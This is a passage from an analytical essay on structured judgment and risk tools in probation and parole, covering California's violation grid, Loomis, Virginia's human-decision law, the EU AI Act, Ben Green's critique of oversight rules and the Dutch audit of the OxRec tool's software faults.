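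The officer's choice within a grid cell may matter more than the cell itself. Martin found that among people who violated early, felony reoffending was lower after referrals to programs and higher after purely restrictive sanctions. Officers may have referred the more promising people, so the sanctions may not explain the whole difference. But a cell marked only "local" doesn't help officers make this choice, and the factors in Serin's framework might.

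Georgia tried prescribing parole officers' responses. Researchers analyzed the records of 39,000 people on parole to find which responses were associated with good outcomes, then wrote fixed protocols based on those patterns. For example, if a higher-risk person with a history of drug abuse tested positive for drugs for the first time, the protocol required a treatment assessment and six months of monthly tests. CrimeSolutions reports that after a year, 24 percent of people in the offices using the protocols had a new misdemeanor arrest, compared with 18 percent elsewhere, and 34 percent had their parole revoked, compared with 27 percent elsewhere. The researchers did not choose the offices at random, so other differences may have contributed. But a response that worked when officers chose it for particular people may not work when it is applied to everyone.

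### California's instrument and the agents who worked around it

California's Parole Violation Decision-Making Instrument is a computerized grid. The state began using it at four sites in November 2008, and its stated purpose, in the California Code of Regulations' *Parole Violation Decision-Making Instrument* (2010), is to help staff impose "proportionate and consistent sanctions". An agent uses it as follows:

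1. She enters the person's name, and the software fills in a risk level from the California Static Risk Assessment, which uses age, sex and criminal record.
2. She enters the violation, which has a severity ranking from 1 to 4.
3. The software combines the two, with an escalation for people convicted of sex offenses, and displays a recommended level of response. A low-risk person with a minor violation gets the least intensive level, such as a reprimand or a behavioral contract. The middle level includes extra drug tests and program referrals. A high-risk person with a severe violation goes back to prison.
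4. She picks a sanction within that level, or moves up or down by citing a "destabilizing" factor, such as worsening addiction, or a "stabilizing" one, such as a steady job.

The criminologist Susan Turner and her colleagues at the University of California, Irvine evaluated the pilot. Their center had developed the risk assessment used in the instrument, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail. Turner (2018), in *Moving California Corrections from an Offense- to Risk-Based System*, reports that agents departed from the recommendation about a third of the time, often because no suitable treatment was available locally. In some cases they sent people back to prison when the software had recommended a milder response. The instrument did not appear to reduce returns to custody, and it did not make agents' responses more consistent. People whose violations went through it reoffended at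 about the same rate as others.

Agents told the researchers that they often had a sanction in mind before they opened the software. If the recommendation was different, they picked stabilizing or destabilizing factors until it matched. They were judging first, but without following set steps.

The agents' two most common reasons for a harsher response were a chronic pattern of violations and a link between the violation and past crimes. Turner interprets this as distrust of the risk score, which already summarizes the criminal record. That seems right for past crimes, but the score counts convictions, and someone can repeatedly miss appointments without being convicted. Ohio's grid included earlier violations, but California's agents had to add them by hand, so some of the overrides may have been a sensible response to a gap in the design.

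Even so, as of January 2025, the California Code of Regulations' *Exclusions from the Mandatory Use of the Parole Violation Decision-Making Instrument* still required agents to use the instrument for nearly all known violations.

### Can structure do more than make decisions consistent?

Consistency is valuable even if it doesn't improve predictions, because two people who do the same thing in similar circumstances should not get different punishments depending on their officer, but a consistent agency can make the same mistake about everyone.

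Defenders of the formula can ask Serin a difficult question about accuracy: if the ratings predict reoffending, why not add them up? Rieger and Lowenkamp did this in their studies, and their results suggest that current facts about a person are informative, which is a reason to include those facts in a score. Neither study shows that an officer who reads the ratings and reaches her own conclusion predicts reoffending more accurately than the total does.

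Defenders of this view reply that officers have to do more than predict. Adding up Paul's ratings wouldn't tell anyone whether he needs a curfew or help finding work. Serin also wanted boards to be able to explain a decision to the person concerned, and to defend it if a release went wrong for reasons they could not have foreseen. This reply is persuasive for decisions about how to respond to a violation, but less so for assigning a supervision level, which depends mostly on a forecast.

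A grid can become another automatic answer, and an officer who reads Paul's cell without checking his record does only what a clerk could do. Supporters of structured judgment can fairly reply that they don't propose this. California's software gave an answer and let agents object, which is a default-and-override arrangement.

They can't dismiss the agents' behavior so easily. An officer who has already decided to send Paul to court can rate his imminent risk as "likely" and his strengths as "none", and the form will support her decision. Her supervisor would see no override to question, just as when an officer adjusts the PCRA's motivation item. If a colleague independently rated a sample of the same files, the agency could at least see which officers' ratings consistently differ from their colleagues'.

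Agencies could also change the order of the steps. The Dutch probation service has its officers score after a structured interview. Software could go further and hide the risk level until the officer has saved her ratings and a proposed response. In Paul's table, the officer would fill in the risk-level row last. The agency could then see how often officers changed their proposals after reading the score, which neither Serin's framework nor California's instrument records.

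## Laws that require a human decision-maker, and the view that they protect little

Defenders of the default and of structured judgment disagree about when an officer should see the score, but both think her judgment adds something. Several courts and legislatures have acted on that belief by requiring that a person make the final decision. The rules vary widely in how much that person must do. A useful way to test them is to apply them to the version of Paul's case in which a clerk has filed another man's arrest under his name, so that the tool wrongly rates him as moderate risk.

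### Loomis and the judge's other reasons

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The presentence report, which gives the judge background on the defendant, included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk scores. Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he could not check how COMPAS had produced his scores because its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret.

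The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in July 2016. Its opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, lets judges consider COMPAS scores within limits. Anyone who includes the scores in a presentence report must attach a written notice of those limits. The notice must also warn that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups, that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority defendants too high, that nobody had yet validated it in Wisconsin, and that it was designed for corrections staff. The judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

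The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. One justice agreed with the result but wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She recalled that "few answers were available" when the court repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked.

The ruling gives little protection to someone already on probation. It covers sentencing, including a judge's use of the score to set conditions and responses to violations. The court observed that the due process protections that guide sentencing may not apply to "many run of the mill correctional decisions", and an officer's choice of supervision level is probably one of them. The court simply expected corrections staff to override scores that didn't fit. It quoted an estimate that staff would disagree with the tool in about 10 percent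 of cases, which is close to the override rates in the federal studies.

One part of the opinion would help Paul if his inflated score reached a Wisconsin judge. Loomis received a list of the 21 questions and answers used for his scores, including his number of past arrests, and the court considered this a real chance to correct the answers. Paul would know that the eighth arrest wasn't his. But the protection comes from showing him the inputs, which an agency could do whether or not a human makes the decision.

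### Virginia drops the written reason

Delegate Cliff Hayes, who sponsored Virginia's House Bill 1642, described its aim as "preventing over-reliance on artificial intelligence tools" in WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). The bill's first version, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), required a qualified person to review a tool's output before using it in a decision about pretrial release, sentencing, probation or parole. The record had to include the tool's recommendation and the person's reason for accepting, changing or rejecting it. This was stricter than an ordinary override rule because officers would have had to give a reason even when they agreed with the tool.

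That duty disappeared as the bill moved through the legislature. The version that both chambers first approved prohibited only using a tool's output as the "sole basis" for a decision, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025). The governor then proposed new wording about a human decision-maker. Legislators accepted it with no votes against, and the law took effect on July 1, 2025, according to VPAP's *HB1642* (2025).

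The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires that decisions, explicitly including those on probation, parole and correctional supervision, be made by the judge or "other person charged with making such decision." It forbids any such decision without a human's involvement. Its definition of a tool includes any algorithm that analyzes data and generates predictions or recommendations, so software that adds up a 15-item risk score probably counts. People can challenge the use of a tool's output where other law already allows it.

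Paul's officer could apparently comply by opening his file, reading "moderate" and clicking to confirm. She would not have to check the arrest or write anything down. The law also no longer includes the "sole basis" wording, so it's hard to see which part of it she would break by relying on the score alone.

### The EU's rules and the Council of Europe's recommendation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026). The ban probably doesn't cover most probation tools, because they also use verifiable facts about crimes the person has committed. The Act lists these broader tools for assessing the risk of reoffending as "high-risk",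 so agencies may use them subject to extra duties. Its definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties, so it should cover probation services. A paper form with fixed points is probably not an AI system under the Act.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists law enforcement among those uses. As of December 2026, European probation services therefore have about a year before these duties bind them.

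The duties go further than Virginia's law. The company that supplies a high-risk tool must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The agency that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to understand the tool's limits, spot signs of malfunction, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the tool's output. A public agency must also assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe how oversight will work.

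These rules mostly concern what the overseer is able to do. If Paul's officer had the training and authority to question his score but didn't look at his arrests, it isn't obvious that anyone has broken them. An agency that gave her no training would clearly have broken them. As adopted in 2024, the Act also required organizations to make sure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. This AI literacy duty took effect alongside the ban and applied whatever the tool's risk, but it set no minimum hours and no test.

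The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has written guidance specifically for prisons and probation. Its *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) advises governments but doesn't bind them. Under the recommendation, AI should assist staff without replacing them. Agencies should use risk assessment results only for managing risk, and "appropriately designated professionals" should make the decisions based on those results. These professionals also keep final responsibility when a tool generates automatic alerts about violations. Users should understand the basics of the technology and the ethical rules for using it, and independent evaluators should regularly check how tools perform and what unintended effects they have.

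Paul's officer would have to make the decision and answer for it, but the recommendation doesn't describe how she should check a score. It helps Paul more, since it calls for human review and an effective complaint procedure when a decision based on AI affects someone's human rights, though he would still have to know that the arrest was in his file.

### A voluntary standard with more detail

The leading voluntary standard in the United States is *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*, which the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan think tank, published in March 2026. A task force led by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of the Texas Supreme Court, developed the standard, which agencies can adapt as they like. Unlike the laws, it defines meaningful human oversight, which requires access to information, enough time, training, the authority to override, documentation and accountability.

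An agency first asks six screening questions, such as whether the tool makes decisions about liberty with no chance of substantial human review. If the tool does, and the agency can't fix the problem, the agency shouldn't use it. The agency then rates the tool's risk as low or substantial. The risk of the tool used on Paul would almost certainly be rated substantial, since the tool uses sensitive personal data and helps determine how closely officers monitor him.

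For a substantial-risk tool, the framework recommends independent validation, a pilot of at least six months, written approval from the head of the agency, and a full reassessment every year. Agencies should train staff on automation bias. Officers should record a reason for every override, and the agency should publish how often they override and why. Agencies that already have a tool should classify it the same way and ask whether they would approve it if someone proposed it today.

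These demands would be hard for a small probation office to meet, and the task force itself asks how smaller agencies could get independent expertise. But the demand for sufficient time deals with a problem that the laws mostly don't cover. An officer with 15 minutes per assessment may be entitled to question Paul's score but have no time to read his arrest records.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the person must do | Must the person give a reason? |
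|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Binding on sentencing courts in Wisconsin | Weigh the score with other factors and don't let it decide on prison or severity | Yes, the judge must explain the independent grounds for the sentence |
| Virginia's law | In force | Make the decision | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Begin on December 2, 2027 | Be able to understand, question and reject the output | No general duty to write one for each decision |
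| Council of Europe recommendation | Advice to governments | Make the decision and take responsibility for it | No |
| Council on Criminal Justice framework | Voluntary | Review the output with enough information, time, training and authority | Yes, for every override |

### Green's argument

Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that human oversight rules do little to protect people and may make things worse. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require oversight to be "meaningful".

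His argument starts from an assumption he finds in all of the policies, that a person looking at an algorithm's output can tell when it is wrong and correct it. If that assumption is false, putting a person in charge does not provide quality control. Few of the policies cite evidence for it, and those that discuss research on the subject mostly express doubts.

He then argues that the evidence contradicts this. People often accept bad advice from machines. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. People also reject good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often been harsher toward Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of how a tool reached its answer don't reliably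 help, and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

Green thinks the job itself partly causes this. An agency buys a tool because it predicts better than staff do, then asks the same staff to spot the tool's mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green argues that each type of policy fails for a different reason. A ban on solely automated decisions has no effect where a person already signs off, as in probation, and elsewhere an agency can comply by adding someone to approve whatever the tool produces. Policies that preserve discretion let officials replace the tool's errors with their own. Policies on meaningful oversight don't define the term, but they generally call for people to be free to disagree with the tool, to understand it and to consider all the relevant information. Criminal justice officials are usually free to disagree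 already, and Green doubts that the other two conditions are achievable or would help much.

The third step is that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none, because it makes people comfortable with a tool they would otherwise question. Green's main example is *Loomis*. The justices had doubts about COMPAS's accuracy and fairness, and responded by telling judges to use discretion. They also approved its use in Loomis's case because it hadn't changed his sentence. But there is no reason to have a score that only supports decisions a judge would have reached anyway, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Green thinks the court should have decided whether COMPAS was good enough, and whether an algorithm should influence a sentence at all.

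Finally, the requirement moves blame from the people who chose the tool to the person using it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and the department disciplined the detective. The chief had separately admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. In Paul's case, an agency could say that his officer made the decision, as Virginia's law requires, and should have noticed the arrest. The agency would not have to explain why it gave her a caseload that left no time to look.

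The second step most needs testing in probation. Much of Green's evidence comes from police, pretrial judges and members of the public in experiments, while a probation officer may know someone for years and see how a prediction turned out. Some of the examples show people deferring too much to an algorithm and others show them overriding it too much, and fixing one problem could worsen the other. Whether the judges' overrides were harmful also depends partly on how one weighs unnecessary detention against missed crimes.

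His claim about false comfort is plausible, but he supports it more with examples than with measurements. Without human oversight, the *Loomis* court might have banned the scores or allowed them with no warnings, so it is unclear whether oversight made the decision possible. His point about blame is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on how well officers spot errors. Even if they caught most errors, the agency's leaders would still have chosen the tool and the caseload.

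### Making the agency show that it works

Green proposes an alternative he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify a tool in writing before using it, and the public or an elected body would have to approve.

The written case addresses two questions. The first is whether the tool should be used in the decision at all. Some uses are unacceptable, and Green includes police use of facial recognition among them. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and whether the tool is trustworthy, meaning that it has passed rigorous tests and outsiders can inspect how it works. If the decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, people can rely mostly on it. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool isn't trustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should use the tool only if research shows that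 it improves their decisions.

Under this approach, a tool's role depends on the decision the officer is making. Paul's supervision level depends mostly on a forecast, so a well-tested tool with published items could have a large role in setting it. Responding to his missed drug tests takes more discretion, so Green would by default leave the score out until someone shows that it helps. A tool with a secret formula would be hard to justify for either decision.

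The second question is whether people can oversee the tool in practice. Green wants experiments before the tool goes into use, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use it. A probation agency could take 200 closed files, plant a mistake like Paul's misfiled arrest in 20 of them, and show only half the officers the tool's risk level. If the officers who saw it caught five of the mistakes and the others caught 15, the agency would know that its safeguard was failing before anyone's supervision depended on it. The agency would also have to keep monitoring once the tool was in use, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

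For the approval stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must report publicly on a surveillance technology and get the city council's consent before using it. State and federal agencies could publish their plans and respond to comments, as US agencies already do with new regulations.

In 2022 Green found no policy that required an agency to test people and a tool together before adopting it. The Council on Criminal Justice's pilot is a step toward such testing, since it compares results with the agency's existing practice. But an agency with an accurate tool could pass that comparison and still not know whether its officers notice the tool's errors. The EU's assessment requires a public agency to describe its oversight arrangements, which is easier than proving that they work.

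The testing in the proposal takes money and staff time, and officers who know they are in an experiment may check files more carefully than they normally would. The proposal also concentrates on new tools, while many probation agencies have used theirs for years. The framework's question about whether an agency would approve its existing tool today is a sensible way to fill that gap.

### What would go if the officer did

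The obvious reply is that nobody can correct a score if nobody has to look at it. Paul's officer might notice his misfiled arrest, which a formula can't detect. Green himself cites an evaluation in which staff overrode many of the errors made by a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. An appeal also needs someone with the authority to change the result, and Paul's right to object would seem to have little value without such a person.

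Green accepts most of this. He opposes simply removing the human, but he objects to treating the human as sufficient reason to adopt a tool. A safeguard that catches one error in four is worth keeping if it adds little burden, but an agency shouldn't claim that it catches every error. On that reading, Virginia's law is harmless in itself but becomes harmful if agencies cite it as a reason not to validate their tools. A duty to record reasons, like the one legislators dropped, would at least have left a record to check.

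He also thinks that good oversight of an unjust tool makes matters worse, because it becomes harder to argue for abandoning the tool. Evidence about officers' accuracy cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about which uses of prediction are acceptable.

### Where the three views disagree

The remaining disagreement among defenders of the default, defenders of structured judgment and Green is about four questions that evidence can help answer.

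- Who catches errors? Defenders of the default rely on the officer and her supervisor, supporters of structured judgment on an officer who has already rated the factors, and Green on the agency's own testing. Some errors are in the tool itself, like those that Dutch inspectors found in their probation service's tool, and an officer looking at one file has little chance of seeing them.
- Do officers defer to the tool? Someone who trusts the formula may welcome this when the score is correct. Supporters of structured judgment think that rating first will reduce it. Green expects it to persist in many settings, though he considers asking people for a preliminary decision a promising idea, and experiments on error detection can test that.
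- Do overrides help? If they usually make predictions worse, the case for Green's caution gets stronger, and so does the case for leaving the score alone.
- Does training change how often officers defer, or how well they override? The EU's rules and the Council on Criminal Justice's framework both rely on it. Green cites research in which training reduced some aspects of automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

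## What audits catch, and the errors in the Dutch probation service's tool

Paul's officer can find the misfiled arrest by going through his record with him. She has no similar way to notice a wrong number in the software that produced his score, because the resulting score looks as plausible as a correct one. Finding that kind of mistake takes an audit. There are several kinds of audit, and an agency that has done one may still know nothing about the errors another would find.

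### Four kinds of audit

| Audit | What the auditor does | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing scores | Works out the score again from the recorded answers | Software faults | Wrong answers in the record, and a poor formula |
| Double-scoring files | Gives the same file to a second officer, who can't see the first one's answers | Careless, slanted or inconsistent scoring | Mistakes that both officers make |
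| Reviewing overrides | Reads the reasons and counts overrides by officer, direction and group | Weak reasons, double-counting, rules that officers keep working around | Every case in which the officer agreed with the tool |
| Validating against outcomes | Compares scores with what people later did, overall and by group | A tool that ranks people badly or misjudges the risk of some group | The cause of the problem |

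Recomputing a score takes the least work, usually a few minutes. If a programming error gives three points instead of two for seven prior arrests, an auditor who adds up Paul's 15 answers by hand gets 9 where the software shows 10. The auditor has to use the published formula, because rerunning the agency's code would repeat the error. If the clerk's mistake is in the record, recomputing won't catch it, because the auditor will count eight arrests just as the software did.

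Double-scoring could catch the clerk's mistake if the second officer goes back to the police records. Its main use is to compare officers. A single disagreement over whether Paul is motivated means little, but over 50 files an agency may find that one officer marks people as unmotivated far more often than her colleagues do. That pattern could reveal that she is adjusting scores to avoid asking for overrides.

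The agreement figures include some agreement that would occur by chance. If two officers each put 80 percent of people in a low band and 20 percent in a higher one at random, they will still agree on 68 percent of files (64 percent both low and 4 percent both higher). Raw agreement of 84 percent would then be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Overrides may reveal errors in the tool as well as how officers make decisions. If officers keep raising the level for people leaving prison and lowering it for people who were never in prison, the score may be wrong about both groups, and officers may be noticing the errors in individual cases.

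A tool that forecasts two years ahead can only be tested on scores that are at least two years old. The test should cover calibration as well as the AUC. A tool is well calibrated if people reoffend at the rate it forecasts, so that of 200 people with a forecast of 30 percent, about 60 reoffend. The total would also be about 60 if half of those people really had a 40 percent risk and the other half 20 percent, so a tool can pass this test overall even when its forecast is wrong for every person. Checking each group separately would show the problem, but with a true rate of around 30 percent, it takes roughly 340 people in a group before a gap of five points is unlikely to be chance, so a small county office can't do this check alone.

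An agency could revalidate its tool every five years, as the National Institute of Justice guidelines recommend, and still miss a software fault. Researchers may calculate scores from raw data instead of using the scores that officers saw, as Johnson and colleagues did for the PCRA. Something similar happened in the Netherlands, with worse results.

### Three faults in OxRec

Three organizations share probation work in the Netherlands: a general service, one run by the Salvation Army and one for people with addictions. Besides supervising people, they advise prosecutors and courts about suspects and convicted people, including which conditions might keep someone from reoffending. Probation officers use a structured questionnaire called the RISC to gather information on nine areas of life, such as housing, money and attitude. As part of the RISC, they also answer 13 questions for OxRec, the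 Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool.

OxRec estimates the chance of any new offense, and of a violent one, within one year and within two. The two-year figure determines the risk level. For any reoffending, below 30 percent is low, 30 to 49 percent is medium and 50 percent or more is high. For violent reoffending, medium starts at 10 percent and high at 30. The services began using the tool in April 2018, according to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

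The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined OxRec, the probation services' tool, between January and October 2025, in its first investigation of algorithms. It published its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), on February 12, 2026. The services had used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The inspectors read the program code, its version history and the design documents, and found three faults that had been in the tool since the start.

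The most serious error was that the software swapped the formulas for detained and non-detained people. This raised the estimated risk of people who had not been in detention and lowered it for people who had. The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. In the forecast of general reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571.

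By luck, the swap cancelled out the second fault. Someone who had spent four months in detention was wrongly counted as not detained, but the swap then gave him the formula for detained people. Correcting only the swap would have made that person's score wrong, which is a good reason to follow the Inspectorate's advice to check the software again after every change.

The drug error is small, but it can change a person's risk category. A model of OxRec's type adds up the weights, and its estimate of a person's rate of reoffending rises exponentially with the total. A total that is 0.059 too low therefore makes a drug user's estimated rate about 6 percent too low. If his two-year risk should have been exactly 30 percent, the tool would put it at about 29 percent, and his report would describe him as low risk instead of medium.

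### Problems that a software test would not find

Some of the tool's weaknesses came from deliberate decisions. The Inspectorate traces the weights to 37,100 Swedish prisoners held at some point between 2001 and 2009. The original model also included migration background and severe mental illness. The Dutch services left out migration background because using it would discriminate directly. The software instead gives everyone 30.75 percent of the weight for a migrant, the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. There were no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so the software assumes that nobody is severely mentally ill. If a man has psychosis, the officer assessing him cannot enter it, and the tool underestimates his risk.

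The services also changed the meaning of 11 of the 13 remaining questions. For example, in Sweden a person counted as having a job if he was paid for at least four hours' work a month, but Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children. The services kept the weights that had been estimated for the Swedish definitions.

OxRec's developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people before the launch. The AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden, and the tool overestimated risk considerably, so they scaled its forecasts down. But the sample dated from 2011 and 2012, and the test covered only the published formula, not how the Dutch software would later apply it. Nobody repeated the validation after 2018, and the services had too few software tests to catch the faults.

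A later validation might also have missed the swap if it had reported only an AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. If the two formulas differ mainly in their starting level, swapping them barely changes the ranking within each group. Comparing forecasts with outcomes separately for detained and non-detained people would have been much more likely to reveal the error.

The inspectors found no errors in how the software scored the services' three tools for men suspected or convicted of sex offenses, the Static-99R, the Stable-2007 and the Acute-2007, although it didn't calculate the combined score that the manuals call for. But researchers had validated only the Static-99R on Dutch men, with data from 1995 to 2002, and had not checked its calibration. An auditor who only recomputed scores would have missed that the tools' accuracy in the Netherlands was largely unknown.

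"High" risk also means different things on these tools. It starts at a 19.6 percent chance of reoffending on the Static-99R and at 50 percent on OxRec's general scale. The software shows officers a percentage for OxRec but not for the Static-99R, so an officer could easily assume the two labels mean the same thing.

### How many people got the wrong risk level?

To estimate the effect of the errors, the Inspectorate used a computer to list every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. For each combination, the Inspectorate calculated the forecast twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch services' tool did.

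| Forecast | Correct risk level | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reoffending | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent reoffending | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

Correcting the software faults and including the two omitted factors would have changed about 21 percent of the general risk levels and 6 percent of the violent ones. The percentages behind the levels were always wrong, though sometimes only by a rounding error. For general reoffending, forecasts that were too low were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points and those that were too high by 6.2, and some were off by more than 15. For violence, the average error was about one point.

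The simulation counts each possible combination of answers once, however, so a combination that hardly ever occurs has the same weight as one that officers see every week. The question about length of detention has four possible answers, and three of them are six months or more. People with long detentions are therefore probably far more common in the simulation than among real clients, who include suspects and people with community sentences. The swap lowered the scores of people with long detentions, so among real clients, scores that were too high may have been more common than the table suggests, and possibly more common than scores that were too low.

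The inspectors presented the 21 percent as an estimate from a simulation and did not check how often the error had occurred in practice. Their press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), went beyond the simulation by rounding the figure up and applying it to actual advice. According to the release, the errors led to a wrong assessment of risk in about a quarter of the services' recommendations. The next day a member of parliament repeated the claim in a written question.

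Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, thinks the Inspectorate overstated the problem. In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), he said that the errors arose in the local software and that the original developers had no part in it. He also rejected the claim that the tool relies on old Swedish data, since his team had adapted it to the Dutch population. His group simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 percent. He added that no more than 3 percent of people in comparable samples have a severe mental illness.

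Fazel is right about who made the software errors. He is half right about the Swedish data, because the adaptation scaled the forecasts down but kept the Swedish weights. The 1 percent figure is harder to judge, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In the Inspectorate's numbers for general reoffending, the typical error was about five points ignoring direction, but only about two if forecasts that were too high offset those that were too low. If Fazel was measuring violent reoffending, which OxRec was originally built to predict, he and the inspectors found much the same thing.

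A tool with a small average error can also assign many people the wrong risk level. A forecast that is one point too low at the 30 percent boundary changes the person's level, while one that is ten points off in the middle of a band may not. Three percent of 43,500 assessments a year is about 1,300, and in those the tool would underestimate the risk of people whose condition probably matters a good deal for their supervision.

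If the services have kept the officers' answers, they could settle this dispute without another simulation by running the correct formula on every assessment from 2024 and counting how many people change level. They could also report the software faults and the omitted factors separately, and show whether the errors mainly affected people in detention or people outside it.

### Would ten files have been enough?

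If 21 percent of real risk levels were wrong, an auditor who recomputed ten random files in 2018 would have had about a 91 percent chance of finding at least one error. Each file had a 79 percent chance of showing the right level, so the chance that all ten did was 0.79^10, or about 9 percent. The check would have taken perhaps an afternoon.

But the 21 percent comes from the simulation, and the true share may have been lower. An auditor using the Dutch version of the formula also would not have counted the omitted factors as errors. The result depends heavily on how common the errors are.

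| Share of risk levels that are wrong | Chance that ten random files include at least one | Files needed for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 91% | 10 |
| 10% | 65% | 22 |
| 6% | 46% | 38 |
| 2% | 18% | 114 |

An auditor can improve these odds by comparing percentages instead of levels. A forecast of 35 percent that should have been 37 is medium either way, so the error shows only in the percentages. Since the swap affected nearly everyone's percentage, an auditor comparing them would probably have found it in the first or second file.

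Invented cases work even better for this. The auditor makes up two people who differ only in whether they have been in detention, enters both and compares the results with the published formula. If the software has the formulas reversed, the results will be reversed too. A third invented person who misuses drugs would test the weight given to drug misuse. A few well-chosen cases reveal an error faster than random files do, though random files are useful for estimating how many people it affects.

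A check that took little effort would probably have caught OxRec's software faults years before the inspectors did, but that doesn't show such checks are worthwhile everywhere. OxRec is well known because it failed, while an agency that recomputed ten files every year and found them all correct would go unreported. The same check would have found no errors in the scoring of the sex-offense tools.

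Finding a fault also helps only if somebody acts on it. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned publicly that OxRec's question about a person's neighborhood could stand in for ethnicity. The services concluded that there was no discrimination, but did not measure it. Five years later, the Inspectorate found that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights listed both the neighborhood score and the question about income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. The services may use such factors only if they can show, among other things, that the factors substantially improve the tool, but they had never compared OxRec with a version that left these factors out. They had also argued that the neighborhood score changes a forecast by only 0 to 2 points on average, which makes it hard to see why they need it.

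The inspectors attributed much of this to how the tools were managed. No single person or committee was responsible for them, and knowledge about them was spread across the three organizations. The services also believed that OxRec was not an AI system, while the Inspectorate considers it a high-risk one under the EU's AI Act, with a compliance deadline of August 2030 because it was already in use.

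To test whether brief audits are worthwhile, auditors could pick 50 agencies at random, recompute 100 scores in each and record how many were wrong, how many people would change level and how long the work took. Relying on volunteers would skew the results, because an agency that offers its software for inspection has probably checked it already. If even two of the 50 agencies had a serious fault, an afternoon of recomputing each year would still seem worthwhile, because one faulty program can affect so many people. If none did, agencies might do better to use the time for double-scoring.

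### What officers did with the scores

The written Dutch procedure is close to the one supporters of structured judgment want. The officer goes through the nine areas of life, forms a view of the risk, and then fills in OxRec and compares its result with her view. If they differ, she can adjust her view or keep it, but is expected to give reasons for departing from the tool. Training materials describe OxRec as an addition to her judgment and never a replacement.

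In practice, the software shows the probation officer the OxRec result and immediately asks for her final judgment. It also automatically copies the percentage and the risk level into her report. The Inspectorate saw a risk that this order of steps would anchor her judgment. She may well have formed her own view before seeing the score, but the software doesn't require her to record it.

Officers' final judgments matched OxRec's level in 78 percent of cases in 2023 and 2024. For the sex-offense tools, the agreement rate was 82.1 percent. Nobody can calculate a switching rate from these figures or tell how many errors officers caught. The 22 percent of cases in which officers disagreed with OxRec could in theory be nearly the same cases as the 21 percent in which its level was wrong, but that is unlikely. A review of those disagreements, more than 9,000 a year, might have shown whether officers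 were correcting errors caused by the swap.

The training favored the tool. In a podcast from the services' academy, officers heard that their unaided judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. OxRec's AUC, 0.68 against a coin's 0.5, falls in a range the inspectors describe as "limited", so the podcast gave officers too favorable a view of how the tool compared with their judgment.

The podcast also discussed what an officer could do when the OxRec rating is low but she thinks the risk is medium. She could check whether the score was only a point or two short of medium and adjust her professional judgment accordingly. It makes sense to remember that a small difference in score can separate two levels. But the advice assumes the percentage is precise to within a point or two, and the general forecasts were typically off by more than that.

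Officers learned much less about how OxRec works. The software doesn't show them the weights, so they can't tell which answers produced a high score. An officer who didn't know that the tool ignores psychosis wouldn't know to distrust its score for a client with psychosis. That omission is probably the most useful thing the training could have taught her.

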